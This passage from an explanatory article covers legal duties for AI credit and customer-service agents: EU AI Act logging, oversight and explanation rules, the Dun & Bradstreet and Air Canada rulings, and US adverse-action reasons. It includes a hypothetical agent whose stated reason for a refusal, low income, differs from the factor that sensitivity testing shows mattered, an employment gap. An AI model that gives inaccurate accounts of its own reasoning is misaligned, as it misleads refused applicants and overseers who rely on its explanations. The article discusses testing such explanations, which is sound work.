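| 13 | Provider | Users can interpret the output, with instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer, which uses the system | Competent staff oversee the system; the deployer keeps logs under its control for at least six months |
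| 86 | Deployer | People affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation |

A bank that builds its own credit agent on a hosted language model and uses the agent under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of that credit system. It therefore has both sets of duties and cannot leave the logging to the company that supplies the language model.

The required logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For a credit agent, useful events to log would include the documents it opened, the model version and any change a loan officer made to its recommendation. Article 12 does not list stated reasoning among the required contents.

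The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a loan that runs for years, and even a complaint made soon after that period could arrive when the logs have already been deleted. Other laws may require longer storage, and financial services law requires banks to keep these logs as part of their records.

Under Article 14, the system's design must enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias. This does not guarantee they will catch errors. The law requires that a competent person can disagree with the system, but sets no minimum share of errors that the person must find. A bank that wants to know whether its oversight works would still have to measure for itself what share of errors its reviewers catch.

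Article 86 covers decisions that rely on most kinds of high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A borrower who is refused a loan might learn that an agent produced a risk rating, that a loan officer relied on it, and that irregular income was the main reason for the refusal. The article does not entitle the borrower to a transcript of the model's reasoning.

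The main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A bank therefore has about another year before the logging and oversight duties apply to its credit agent.

### Explaining an automated refusal

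The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made about them solely by automated means. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

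The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. A company can work this out by rerunning the case with different data, without knowing everything about the model's computation. Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

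The word "actually" matters for language models because the reason a model gives may not be the reason for its decision. If an agent rejects an applicant because of a gap in employment but writes that income was too low, the explanation is concise and easy to understand, yet it does not describe the principles the company actually applied. The ruling did not concern a language model, so courts have yet to settle how a company should establish the real factors behind a model's decision.

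US law imposes a similar duty on lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application. Citing the lender's "internal standards" or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

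In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew the circular.

A lender can use sensitivity analysis to test an agent's explanation before repeating it in a letter. In a hypothetical example, the agent refuses an applicant and writes, "Income is too low for a loan of this size." The lender runs three versions of the application 20 times each to allow for variation between runs.

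| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 19 |
| Income raised by 20% | 18 |
| Three-month gap in employment removed | 4 |

The employment gap appears to have mattered far more than income. A letter that gave only low income as the reason would repeat the agent's words accurately but probably still break the rule. However, the test covers only factors that someone thought to change, and a 20% increase in income may be too small to show its effect.

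In a simpler design for routine loans, the agent extracts income, employment and payment history from the documents, a person or another check confirms the figures, and the scoring formula makes the decision. The bank can then take the reasons for the decision directly from the formula. This design loses the agent's ability to weigh unusual circumstances, so the bank might send applications that involve them to a loan officer.

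### Liability for a wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had used the airline's website to book flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued. It also linked to a page where the airline explained that it did not give this discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

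Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

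The tribunal based its ruling against Air Canada on the chatbot's false statement, Moffatt's reasonable reliance on it, his loss, and the airline's failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the ruling did not depend on whether the answer came from a language model or a script, and nobody had to find out how the software had produced it.

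Under that last element, a company that had tested its chatbot on refund questions, monitored its answers and corrected known errors could at least argue that it had taken reasonable care. The chatbot's explanation of its answer would add little, because it would not show what the company had done to prevent mistakes. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Other claims, such as breach of contract, may not depend on care. If the invoice company pays a supplier $1,000 instead of $1,200, it still owes $200, however carefully it tested the agent.

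### Is there a duty to validate stated reasoning?

None of the laws and rulings described here imposes a general duty to validate a model's stated reasoning. This section groups them by what they do require, alongside guidance on the same subject.

| Subject | Law | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Liability for negligent misstatements, as in *Moffatt* | OCC on false statements about fees and rates |
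| Records of steps | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | OCC on reconstructing significant actions |
| Reasons for the person affected | EU data protection law; AI Act, Article 86; US credit law | OCC on explainability as a risk factor |
| Human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | OCC and Singapore's agentic AI framework |
| Validation of stated reasoning | No general duty | Guidance can recommend it but cannot make it a legal duty |

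The closest thing to such a duty arises when a company uses an agent's explanation to meet another obligation. A lender that copies the explanation into a refusal letter is responsible for the accuracy of the reasons in it, so it has to test whether those reasons influenced the decision. If the lender gets its reasons from a scoring formula instead, it has no comparable legal need to check what the agent wrote.

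An article in the newsletter Open Banker argues that US supervisors should make this separation explicit by telling banks that they need not explain a generative model's inner workings, and by encouraging them to make the system observable enough that they can act when something goes wrong. It suggests methods such as tracing agents' decision paths, intermediate states and interactions, but acknowledges that traces can be incomplete and that a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached its output. This is a sensible basis for supervising a bank's internal processes, but it would not be enough for a refused borrower, who is entitled to the actual reasons for the refusal even if the bank can produce a record of every step.
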